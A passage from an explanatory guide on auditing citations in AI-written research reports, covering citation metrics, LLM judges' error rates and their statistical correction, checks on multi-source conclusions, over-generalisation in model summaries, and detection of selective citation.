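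Other researchers use the same names for different quantities. Chaganti's own "citation precision" is the share of cited papers that also appear in a human-written reference list, whether or not they support the claim. Schreieder and colleagues counted 300 evaluation metrics in the papers they surveyed, so it is best to look up each score's formula before comparing two scores.

SourceCheckup, the automated pipeline that Wu and colleagues built for medical answers, uses another rule. It checks every statement against every source in the answer, and a statement passes if at least one source supports it. This removes the need to guess which text a marker covers, but a statement can pass even when its marker is on the wrong source. A statement that needs two sources fails because neither supports it alone, so the second row in the example above would fail and the score would be 40%. In the final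 version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search had no supporting source, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

### Working links and missing facts

Onweller and colleagues applied three of the five checks to their 14 research agents: whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For each of the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic. Only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of citations passed the check on facts.

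The researchers also tested two of the models with different limits on tool calls. The table gives the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22, an average of 42. Links and topics held up at every depth. Onweller and colleagues conclude that too much information makes models worse at reporting what their sources contain, but that conclusion may depend on how the judge worked.

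The LLM judge gave a score of zero if the cited page contradicted the facts or didn't mention them, or if the judge was uncertain. The paper calls the result factual accuracy, but it measures how often the cited page supports the claim, so a true statement with the wrong page attached fails.

The judge of the topic was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper doesn't specify whether the judge of the facts was given more. If it wasn't, any fact from further down the page would fail the check. That could lower all the scores, but it would explain why they fell as searches went deeper only if deeper searches led to longer pages.

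*Citations judged alone.* The judge compared each sentence with one source at a time. In the invented answer above, both citations in the second row would fail, although A and C together support the whole sentence. An agent that has read more pages may well combine more of them in a sentence, which would lower its score even if its sources supported every sentence. Judging the same sentences against all their sources together would show how much of the fall this explains.

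The paper's results may rest on small samples. It describes 130 questions, but one model's success rate is 83.3%, which does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 130. All the success rates fit 30 questions per model. The percentages in the table also fit small counts. GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be as few as 11 citations out of 14, which would give a 95% interval of 52% to 92%. Sampling error in the citations alone is unlikely to explain its drop to 16.7%, though the citations may come from very few reports. Claude Opus 4.6's decline is much less certain, and almost all of it happened by 50 calls.

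The fall for GPT-5.4 is therefore probably real, but the cause is not known. Chaganti's experiment, which used one small model and varied how much of each source it saw while writing, suggests another possibility. When the model saw 400 characters per source, an entailment model found support for 45% of the cited claims. When it saw 1,500, the figure was 58%. If an agent that reads many pages keeps only a little of each, the share of its claims that are supported could fall in the same way. This is a guess, because Chaganti did not vary the number of searches.

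### How often human authors get it wrong

Human authors also cite sources that don't support their claims. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 references in the medical literature. They call any claim with a reference a "quotation", so most of their quotations are sourced claims in the sense used here. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and that 8.0% were seriously wrong. The rate has not improved since the 1980s.

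In a typical serious error, the source doesn't mention the subject of the claim. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that the review had taken from another paper, but AI audits usually don't.

This makes 17% a rough baseline at best. Individual studies vary so much that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find anything from 5% to 46%. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate of 23% in Onweller and colleagues' test is within that range, and GPT-5 Mini's 61% is well above it. The human figures mostly describe peer-reviewed articles, which authors and editors had a chance to correct. Nobody had edited the AI reports.

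### Does the source suit the question?

News story B may support "users slept 22 minutes longer" as well as A does, but A is the better source because B only repeats A. A page from the app's maker might contain the same sentence, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether the app works.

Seo and colleagues tried to measure this on a large scale. They asked ten AI search models 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask specialists for advice. Specialists in each field had rated, from 1 to 5, how suitable each type of source was for questions in that field, and each citation received the matching score. For example, a personal blog may be good enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Of the 761,495 citations that the researchers could evaluate, 27.1% came from an unsuitable type of source, and 30.6% failed a separate check on whether the answer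 reflected its source.

The models that did well on one check often did badly on the other. GPT-5 used unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%. Claude Haiku's figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the evidence for a general rule is weak. They found that the provider explains 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality, so their ten models amount to little more than five independent cases.

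The type of source is also a crude guide to its quality. Judging by type alone would reject a specialist's careful blog post but accept a badly designed study because it is research. *SourceBench* (2026) scores the page itself on eight measures, including accuracy, objectivity, freshness and authority. This is closer to what a reader needs, but it requires judging every page. For a short audit, checking who published the page, when, and whether it is the original source is usually enough, starting with the statements a reader would act on.

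### People, entailment models and LLM judges

The judge can be a person, an entailment model or an LLM. An entailment model is small, takes little compute and outputs a score that the auditor can set a threshold on. An LLM judge needs more compute, but it can process a long page and output an explanation with its verdict.

People also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement with one person is the wrong target for an LLM judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several LLM judges with one annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The table shows those results alongside others from this section.

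| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters of medical references (Baethge and Jergas) | Each other | Kappa 0.73 on average |
| Two annotators of clinical claims (Zhang and colleagues) | Each other | 91%, kappa 0.85 |
| LLM judge of the same claims (Zhang and colleagues) | Each annotator | 91% and 89%, kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
| GPT-4 on medical statements (Wu and colleagues) | Majority of three doctors | 88% |
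| GPT-4o mini on five tasks (Seo and colleagues) | Majority of three people | Kappa 0.79 to 0.88 |
| LLM judges of summaries (*Averaging Bias*) | One annotator | 71% to 90% |

LLM judges can thus come close to human agreement, but Zhang and colleagues' judge had only a short quotation to read, which is much easier than finding a fact in a long web page.

A useless judge can also have a high percentage of agreement. If 90% of the claims in a sample are supported, a judge that passes every claim agrees with a perfect human checker 90% of the time but finds no errors. The auditor instead needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of supported claims it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

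*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured both for five automatic judges on 208 human-labeled scientific claims.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| The checker from OpenScholar, a research agent | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.92 |
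| RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 0.25 | 0.97 |

When the same five judges checked the citations in one set of AI answers, the share each called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Two studies can therefore report very different error rates for equally good systems just because they used different judges.

The judges differ mostly in how strict they are, not in how well they tell supported claims from unsupported ones. Goo and colleagues measured the chance that AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa would each score a supported claim above an unsupported one. The results were 0.88, 0.87 and 0.90, too close to rank them. But the three rarely flagged the same citations. Their agreement was only 0.27 to 0.30, where 1 would mean identical lists. A person should therefore confirm each citation that a single judge flags as bad.

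Tuning the judge's instructions to match human labels can help, but the tuned prompt needs to be tested on labels not used for tuning. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a prompt tuned with a DeepSeek model on 540 examples. On 108 new examples, DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises near misses less than large ones, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. A Kimi model with the same prompt stayed at 0.71.

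### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge passes 80% of the claims in an audit. From a test on claims with human labels, the auditor knows that it passes 95% of supported claims and 40% of unsupported ones. If $\theta$ is the true share of supported claims, the judge's pass rate $p$ has two parts:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Here $q_1$ is the sensitivity, 0.95, and $q_0$ is the specificity, 0.60. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend, which Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening in 1978:

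$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.80 - 0.40}{0.95 - 0.40} \approx 0.73$$

So the true rate is about 73%. Of every 100 claims, the judge passes 69 of the 73 that have support and 11 of the 27 that don't, for a total of 80.

When a system's true rate is above 89%, this judge's pass rate is too low, because the good claims it rejects outnumber the bad claims it passes. The judge also makes systems look more alike. If two systems have true rates of 60% and 90%, it reports 73% and 89.5%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 16.5 points.

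The correction adds uncertainty, because the auditor has only estimated the sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The judge has assessed $n$ claims in the audit, and people have labelled $m_1$ supported and $m_0$ unsupported claims for the test. With $n = 500$ and 100 of each kind in the test, the 95% margin is about 10 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the uncorrected 80%. Even if the judge assessed an unlimited number of claims, the margin would still be about 7 points, so at that stage more human labels are the better investment. (Like the formula for sampling error, this one treats the claims as independent.)

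A weak judge makes the correction unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) attributes this to the denominator, $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which is zero for a judge that does no better than chance. The denominator is 0.55 in the example but 0.22 for DeBERTa in Goo and colleagues' test, where small errors in the inputs would grow more than fourfold.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in the audit as in the test. In a typical use, reported in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 decided whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. Its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. The researchers applied those figures to 65,704 pairs and list the assumption of constant error rates as a limitation.

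Goo and colleagues' results show that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between test claims and AI answers. Four of their five judges passed no more than half of the supported claims in the test. At that rate, they could have passed at most half of the citations in the AI answers, but every judge passed about 82% or more. The test claims were evidently much harder, and putting the test's error rates into the formula would give a true rate above 100%. The labelled claims therefore have to resemble the ones in the audit, and it is safest to take them from the audit itself.

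If people are going to label claims from the audit anyway, there is a simpler method. The auditor takes one random sample of the claims that the judge passed and another of those it failed, and has people check both. Suppose 95 of 110 passes and 20 of 110 failures turn out to have support. The estimate is then

$$0.80 \times \frac{95}{110} + 0.20 \times \frac{20}{110} \approx 0.73,$$

the same as before. This needs no assumption about error rates elsewhere, but the result can't be carried over to another system, where a pass from the same judge may be more or less reliable. The Rogan–Gladen correction can be reused when the share of supported claims changes, as long as the sensitivity and specificity don't.

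### Using a judge to find the bad citations

An editor who has to fix a report needs a list of bad citations more than an error rate. Goo and colleagues describe a way to set the score below which a citation goes on that list, so that few bad citations are left off. Their method needs a judge that scores each citation, with low scores for poor support, and a set of citations that people have found to be unsupported.

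With 99 such citations and a target of catching 90%, the steps are as follows:

1. Let the judge score all 99, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Compute $k = \lceil (99 + 1) \times 0.90 \rceil = 90$.
3. Use the 90th score as the threshold, and flag every citation in the report that scores at or below it.

If a new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking of the 99, the chance that it scores no higher than the 90th is at least 90%. This holds even for a poor judge, but a poor judge also flags many good citations. The method doesn't limit how many, so with a weak enough judge the editor would end up checking nearly the whole report.

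The guarantee also depends on the 99 examples resembling the new errors. If most of the examples are citations to irrelevant pages, and most of the report's errors are missing conditions and slightly wrong numbers, the errors will tend to score higher than the examples, and more than 10% may get through. Goo and colleagues therefore advise resetting the threshold with unsupported citations from the field where the judge will be used.

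## Checking conclusions drawn from several sources

An auditor who checks a synthesis against one source at a time will often misjudge it. The auditor may reject a sound conclusion because no single source contains it, or accept an unsound one because every source is on the right subject.

Automated scoring has the same problem. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), an LLM judge compares a claim with each of its cited sources separately, and gives 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Take the question from Worledge and colleagues about whether two film directors come from the same country. The answer, no, rests on four quoted passages, which amount to this:

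1. *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* is an Argentine film by Enrique Dawi.
2. Dawi was an Argentine director.
3. *Joy Division* is a British-German-Hungarian film by Reg Traviss.
4. Traviss is a British director.

None of them gives the answer alone, so none of the citations can score 1.

### Testing the sources together

The remedy is to test the cited passages together, as citation recall does, for joint entailment. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, do this by joining the passages into one text. Let $\phi(P, s)$ be 1 if an entailment model finds that text $P$ entails statement $s$, and 0 if it doesn't. A statement with cited passages $C$ has full support if

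$$\phi(\text{concat}(C), s) = 1.$$

A passage $c$ counts as irrelevant if it can't support the statement alone and the others can do so without it:

$$\phi(c, s) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(\text{concat}(C \setminus \{c\}), s) = 1.$$

The answer follows only from all four film passages together, so all four are relevant. The sample answer in Worledge and colleagues' paper cites only passages 1, 3 and 4. Passage 1 calls the film Argentine, but a film and its director can come from different countries, as *Joy Division* shows. The answer is correct, but strictly it should also cite passage 2.

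Citing a conclusion drawn from several sources is harder for systems that write first and look for citations afterwards, because they have to find a set of passages that together support it. Ten candidate passages can form 1,023 sets. Worledge and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason Gemini, which gave at most one citation per sentence when they tested it in 2024, fully supported only 15.0% of its sentences.

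The sentence "Two reports show that the app helps shift workers [A][B]" cites two sources about the app. Both contain the finding that nurses slept longer, so each arguably supports part of the sentence. Citation precision is then 100%. A check of whether the sources are on topic would also pass both.

Models can mistake a related paper for one that answers the question. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test in which six AI systems received a set of papers and judged how closely they matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match (68%), but the interval runs from 38% to 100%, so the exact rate is very uncertain.

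### Premise by premise

Joining the sources is enough when the conclusion follows strictly. For anything looser, the auditor needs to see the reasoning:

1. List the premises that the conclusion takes from its sources.
2. Check each premise against its source, as for any sourced claim.
3. Write out any premise that the conclusion needs but no source contains.
4. Ask whether the conclusion follows, and how strongly.

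Most bad syntheses fail at step 3. In *Missci*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) applied this step to 184 false health claims that cited real studies. What each study supported did not imply the false claim, so annotators wrote down the false premises that would have to be added for the claim to follow. They accepted strong inductive support instead of requiring strict entailment, because scientific evidence rarely offers more.

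One claim was that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19. The cited study had found that chloroquine reduced infection in cell cultures by the coronavirus that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak. The claim follows from this finding only if hydroxychloroquine acts like chloroquine, both coronaviruses respond to the drug in the same way, a drug that works in cells also works in people, and reducing infection amounts to a cure.

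The claims had an average of 2.4 such gaps. Where three people annotated the same claim, each found 72.5% of the gaps on average, so a second reader is useful. An auditor will probably find a smaller share, since these annotators worked from professional fact-checks that explained what was wrong. The annotators often disagreed about which fallacy a gap involved (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement), so writing down the missing premise is more useful than debating which fallacy it is.

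For step 4, the auditor can look for a counterexample, a situation in which every premise is true and the conclusion is false. The premises entail the conclusion exactly when no counterexample exists. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, used a program to search for counterexamples in logic puzzles. Premises that contradict each other can't all be true, so they have no counterexample and formally entail every conclusion. Ansari and Liza therefore check separately that the premises are consistent. An auditor should do the same, because a synthesis of sources that disagree has to address the disagreement.

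A synthesis can fail the test even when its reasoning is sound. In Ansari and Liza's study, 230 steps in human-written solutions did not follow from the premises that the writer had cited. When the program supplied all the premises of the puzzle, 191 of those steps did follow. Of the other 39, 21 were errors of human reasoning and the rest were mistakes in translating or annotating the data. A synthesis that fails against its cited sources is therefore worth retesting against every source in the answer. A smaller share will probably pass the second test in web research, where the sources may not contain all the necessary premises.

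An LLM judge can follow the same procedure if its instructions are strict enough. *CompareDR* (2026) allows its judge to accept several sources as jointly supporting a claim, but not to supply a missing premise. The judge must keep every condition, date and denominator, and give separate verdicts on whether the cited sources support the claim and whether all the available evidence does.

A short scale, such as "follows", "likely" and "possible", is enough for judging the strength of a conclusion. *CalBrief* (2026), a small benchmark that tests whether models correctly state the strength and scope of their conclusions, attributes most of the models' excess caution to the number of labels they could choose from.

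### The films and the app

The film answer passes easily. Its sources state all four premises, and the conclusion follows from them given two safe assumptions. One is that the Reg Traviss who directed *Joy Division* is the Reg Traviss of the biography, and the other is that an Argentine or British director comes from Argentina or Britain. It's hard to think of a realistic counterexample to either.

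The app's conclusion needs more help:

| Premise | Origin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| After eight weeks, nurses with the app slept 22 minutes longer per night | A | Supported |
| A second report contains the same finding | B | Supported, but B describes A's trial |
| The nurses worked shifts | Unstated | Plausible; A's description of the participants should settle it |
| Other shift workers would respond as the nurses did | Unstated | No evidence in A or B |
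| A gain at eight weeks is enough to say that the app "helps" | Unstated | Doubtful, since A found no significant difference at six months |

A counterexample is easy to find. The app might help nurses and do nothing for factory workers, or help everyone for two months and nobody after that. The word "show" claims far more than the premises allow. They would support something like "In one trial, nurses with the app slept longer at eight weeks, so it may help other shift workers for a short time." (The double-counted trial and the missing source C are further problems, which this test alone won't reveal.)

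### Common faults

Most invalid syntheses rely on one of a few unstated premises. In the table, the cancer example comes from *meta-pipe* (2026), a system that writes medical reviews and scans its own text for overstated claims. The diabetes and coffee examples are real summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected from OpenAI's models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. The misquotation figures come from the BBC and EBU audits, and the last example uses the invented sleep trials.

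| Fault | What the sources contain | What the answer concludes | Unstated premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group extended to all | A study of one type of breast cancer | "All patients with cancer should" have the treatment | Other cancers respond in the same way |
| Correlation turned into cause | Among women with past gestational diabetes, more healthy factors went with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes | Every further healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk" | Nothing else about the women explains the difference |
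| A past result turned into a general rule | Coffee did not produce significantly more early heartbeats in the people studied | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them | The result holds for other people, amounts and times |
| Figures with different definitions compared | 13% of quotations were faulty in one audit, and 12% of answers with quotations in another | Misquotation fell from 13% to 12% | Both audits measured the same thing |
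| Two sources merged | A: 120 nurses, 22 minutes more sleep. C: 900 people, no effect | In a trial of 900 people, users slept 22 minutes longer | A's result belongs to C's trial |

The first three faults also occur with one source, where they make a sourced claim fail. They are harder to notice in a synthesis because there is no single sentence to compare with the original.

A check that splits sentences into smaller claims can miss errors that come from merging sources. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) recommends splitting because scoring whole sentences is too harsh on those with several premises. But if the merged sentence becomes "a trial had 900 people" and "users slept 22 minutes longer", C supports one claim, A supports the other, and the false link between them is lost. At least one of the smaller claims has to keep that link ("users in the trial of 900 people slept 22 minutes longer").

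This kind of error seems to be common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced the numbers in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' files. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were real values from a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The other 6 were missing from the files.

A good place to start is with words that may overstate the evidence. The scan in *meta-pipe* flags "consistently" when the combined studies disagree widely, and "long-term" when they lasted a year. A flagged word may still be justified.

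LLM judges can do more than match words. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers planted overclaims in a paper without changing any numbers, such as claiming that a result on one dataset held for two. An LLM auditor found every one in three runs, with two false alarms. This is encouraging, but planted errors tend to be clearer than natural ones, so the result doesn't establish how many real overclaims such an auditor would catch.

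### How often models over-generalise

Peters and Chin-Yee provide the most detailed measurements. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of research abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it did at least one of three things:

- It described a whole category without a quantity ("statins reduce cardiovascular events"), which linguists call a generic.
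- It put the result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

The newer models summarised 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 already had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the other 80 conclusions each model made broader. The simple prompt just asked for a summary, while the accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
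|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 of 80 | 73 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 29 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 of 80 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 of 80 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 of 80 | 8 of 80 |

The paper's headline range for the top three models in the table is 26% to 73%. This is lower than these counts imply because the calculation divides by all 100 abstracts and subtracts the few summaries that were narrower than the original.

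Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model tested with both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across the study, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies may lead models to produce them, but they didn't test this.

They also compared the models' summaries of the full articles with summaries that medical experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries (3.06 to 7.70). That comparison included no Claude model, and press officers might well do worse than the Journal Watch experts.

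These rates measure wording, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the evidence justified the broader conclusion. In one of their examples, DeepSeek changed "was associated with" to "is associated with" in a summary about weight-loss surgery, which would mislead few readers. But their three categories don't include turning a correlation into a cause. The figures suggest a strong tendency to broaden conclusions, but the rate of harmful errors is unknown. They also describe single-document summaries by models that are now old.

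A later study tested newer models, but on a different task. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, had 432 people and two models rate how widely 18 research findings applied, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the finding was a generic, ChatGPT-5 rated it 0.25 points higher than laypeople did and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated it 0.53 points higher, while biomedical researchers rated it 0.48 points lower.

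The participants also chose the best wording for a significant result of medium size. ChatGPT-5 picked the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time, compared with 6% for people. Most people preferred "This study suggests", and so did DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5 would plausibly over-generalise in summaries too, but the researchers didn't ask it to write any.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more favourable results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 75 questions about individual cancer papers without inventing or distorting anything. By the $3/n$ rule, that is still compatible with an error rate of about 4%. Answering specific questions about one paper is also much easier than writing a report that combines many. In *DeepFact* (2026), 27.0% of the claims in deep research reports were unsupported,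 not counting those that the researchers had altered on purpose. The errors included narrow findings generalised too far and results credited to the wrong experiment.

Sometimes the over-generalisation is already in the source. *Frontier Lag* (2026) estimates that 52.5% of abstracts of AI evaluations generalise from a result about particular models to AI as a whole. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An agent that reads only abstracts can therefore report each one accurately and still draw too strong a conclusion. For an important premise, the auditor should read the results and discussion.

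### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia avoids these problems by banning almost all synthesis. Under its no original research policy, an editor may not combine claims from two sources to reach or imply a conclusion that neither source states, unless a reliable source has already published that argument about the topic. The ban also covers combining separate parts of one source.

The word "imply" matters because small changes in wording can suggest different conclusions. In the policy's example, the first version is that the United Nations aims to keep the peace, "but" there have been 160 wars since its creation. The second changes "but" to "and", and "160" to "only 160". The facts are identical, but readers would form the opposite opinion of the UN. Neither version states a conclusion, so an auditor who looks only for words like "therefore" would miss both.

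In another example, Smith has accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from somebody else's book. A Wikipedia editor then adds a Harvard writing manual's definition of plagiarism, which suggests that Jones is innocent. The definition is accurate, but the manual isn't about this dispute, so the editor would need a source that applies the definition to Smith and Jones.

The policy makes an exception for routine calculations, such as adding numbers, converting units or working out somebody's age. The exception does not cover comparing statistics from sources with different methods, which is the error in the misquotation example above.

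The ban makes sense for an encyclopedia, which is meant to summarise what others have published. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, often under a pseudonym, so a reader has no particular reason to trust an editor's own inference. The rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on bad arguments, because editors who disagree about whether C follows can still agree on whether a source contains it.

People usually ask for a research report because they can't find a source that answers their question. A system that strictly followed Wikipedia's rule could list the four facts about the film directors but not add the answer "no". Worledge and colleagues found this problem when they examined 40 of their quotation-only system's less useful answers to questions that required several sources. Of these, 21 gave the premises without the conclusion. Wikipedia's rule is therefore useful to an auditor of research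 reports for finding syntheses but not for judging them, because it would fail the sound ones too.

### Should a synthesis carry citations?

The case for putting citations on the conclusion is that they show what it rests on, so an auditor can check the premises without guessing which earlier sentences matter. The sources also stay attached if someone copies the sentence elsewhere. Omitting the citations lowers a system's score on the usual benchmarks. Gao and colleagues give a statement with no citation a recall of 0, however well the preceding sentences support it.

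The argument against putting citation markers on a synthesis is that readers may take them as they would after a sourced claim, and conclude from "the app helps shift workers [A][B]" that A's researchers said so. Adding markers can make this worse, because sources that each supply one premise look like sources that agree. As Gao and colleagues note, human writers often cite redundant sources to appear more credible, so readers have some reason to take a row of citations as a sign of agreement. How many readers do so is an open question, because citation benchmarks measure whether sources support a claim, not what readers infer from a marker.

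The danger depends on how strictly the conclusion follows from the sources. Citing all four passages for the film answer is harmless because together they entail it. In the shift-worker example, A's researchers could agree with everything in their report and still reject the conclusion.

For looser conclusions, it's safer to cite each premise where it appears and refer to the premises in words in the conclusion, as in "Since the nurses slept longer at eight weeks, the app may also help other shift workers for a time." If the premises are pages away, the writer can repeat the citations and state what each source contributes, as in "A found the gain in nurses; no cited study tested other shift workers."

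## Detecting selective citation

Selective citation means citing a subset of the evidence in a way that implies wider or more uniform support than the evidence gives. An answer can mislead in this way even when every citation passes the checks described so far, because those checks start from the cited sources and can't reveal a problem with how they were chosen.

The sleep answer ended with "Two reports show that the app helps shift workers [A][B]". Suppose an editor notices the unjustified step from nurses to all shift workers, and rewrites the passage:

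> A trial found that nurses who used the app slept 22 minutes longer per night after eight weeks [A]. A news report also describes a gain of 22 minutes [B].

Both sentences are true, and each source fully supports its sentence, so citation precision and recall are both 100%. But many readers will conclude that two sources found the gain independently and that nobody found otherwise. In fact, B only reports A's trial, and C, which found no effect, is still missing.

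This passage cites selectively in two ways: it leaves out contrary evidence (C), and it cites two sources (A and B) that rest on one study. A third form would be to write "Research shows that the app adds 22 minutes of sleep [A]", which makes one trial sound like a body of research. All of these can happen unintentionally. For example, a system that searches for "sleep app benefits" may never find C.

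### Greenberg's citation network

The classic account of selective citation, Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), concerns human authors. Greenberg studied the claim that the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce and are injured by β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language PubMed papers that addressed this claim and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it. The paper describes three kinds of distortion.

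*Citation bias* means systematically ignoring papers that conflict with a claim. Greenberg compared how often ten papers containing primary data were cited. Four supported the claim and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these data, but would have received 40% if all ten had been cited equally often. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Two of the six neglected papers also came from that laboratory, so the bias seems to have been against the results rather than the researchers.

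*Amplification* is the spread of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as review articles. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical citations reached only 21. Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations from one paper to the next, and found that four reviews by a single research group lay on 95% of them.

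*Invention* is the creation of apparent facts through citation. Some papers stated as fact that the protein builds up before other abnormalities appear, and cited papers that had only proposed this as a hypothesis. Three other papers cited a study as confirming the claim, although it had found none of the molecules in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

Checking each claim against its source catches most invention, because the cited paper doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't catch citation bias or amplification. For example, if a review states that the protein accumulates in muscle, a citation to that review passes the "according to" test even though the review contains no data.

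Greenberg did not test whether the claim was true. The case is also extreme, since each supportive paper received, on average, more than 20 times as many citations as each critical one. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, which covers research on a chemical used in plastics, found that positive studies were only about 1.5 times as likely to be cited as negative ones, in line with a meta-analysis across several fields. For the stroke drug tPA, *Citation bias favoring positive clinical trials of thrombolytics for acute ischemic stroke* reports a larger gap. Authors cited trials with a significant benefit over three times as often as neutral trials, and nearly ten times as often as negative ones. An AI system that finds papers through reviews or citation counts would plausibly inherit such a bias, even if its own choices were neutral.

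### A procedure for one claim

To check a claim for selective citation, an auditor can follow these steps:

1. Restate the claim as a neutral question.
2. Search for evidence against the claim as well as for it.
3. Assemble a candidate pool, which is all the relevant documents that the answer could have cited.
4. Trace each document to the data it rests on.
5. Count the independent lines of evidence on each side.
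6. Compare the balance of the cited evidence with the balance of the available evidence.

For the sleep app, the neutral question is "Does the app change how long shift workers sleep?" The search should include phrases such as "no effect" and "no significant difference" alongside "improves sleep".

As with sampling, the auditor should decide in advance which databases to search for the pool, which dates to cover and which types of document to include. The pool should contain only documents that were available when the system ran.

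If the system keeps a log, comparing the documents it retrieved with those that an independent search finds can show whether the search missed C or the system retrieved C but left it out when writing. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents by adding one plausible document with a wrong answer to the material they search. Some agents reached the wrong conclusion even after retrieving decisive evidence against it.

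The last three steps give the following result for the app:

| Source | Data it rests on | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | Trial of 120 nurses | 22 minutes more sleep at eight weeks, no significant difference at six months |
| B | The same trial as A | Adds no evidence |
| C | Trial of 900 people | No effect |

The answer cites two sources in favour and none against, although the larger of the two trials in the pool found no effect. A fair version would be: "One trial of 120 nurses found 22 minutes more sleep after eight weeks but no significant difference at six months [A]. A trial of 900 people found no effect [C]." If few of C's participants worked shifts, C is weaker evidence about shift workers, and the writer can say so.

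This takes far longer than checking a citation, so in most audits it makes sense only for conclusions a reader would act on.

### Several citations, one origin

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, measured how often a search assistant cites several pages with a single origin. They took 256 answers from Tencent's assistant Yuanbao, all of which had passed the service's own check for correctness. Their test asks a series of questions about each answer and stops at the first failure:

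1. Does a core claim cite a relevant document?
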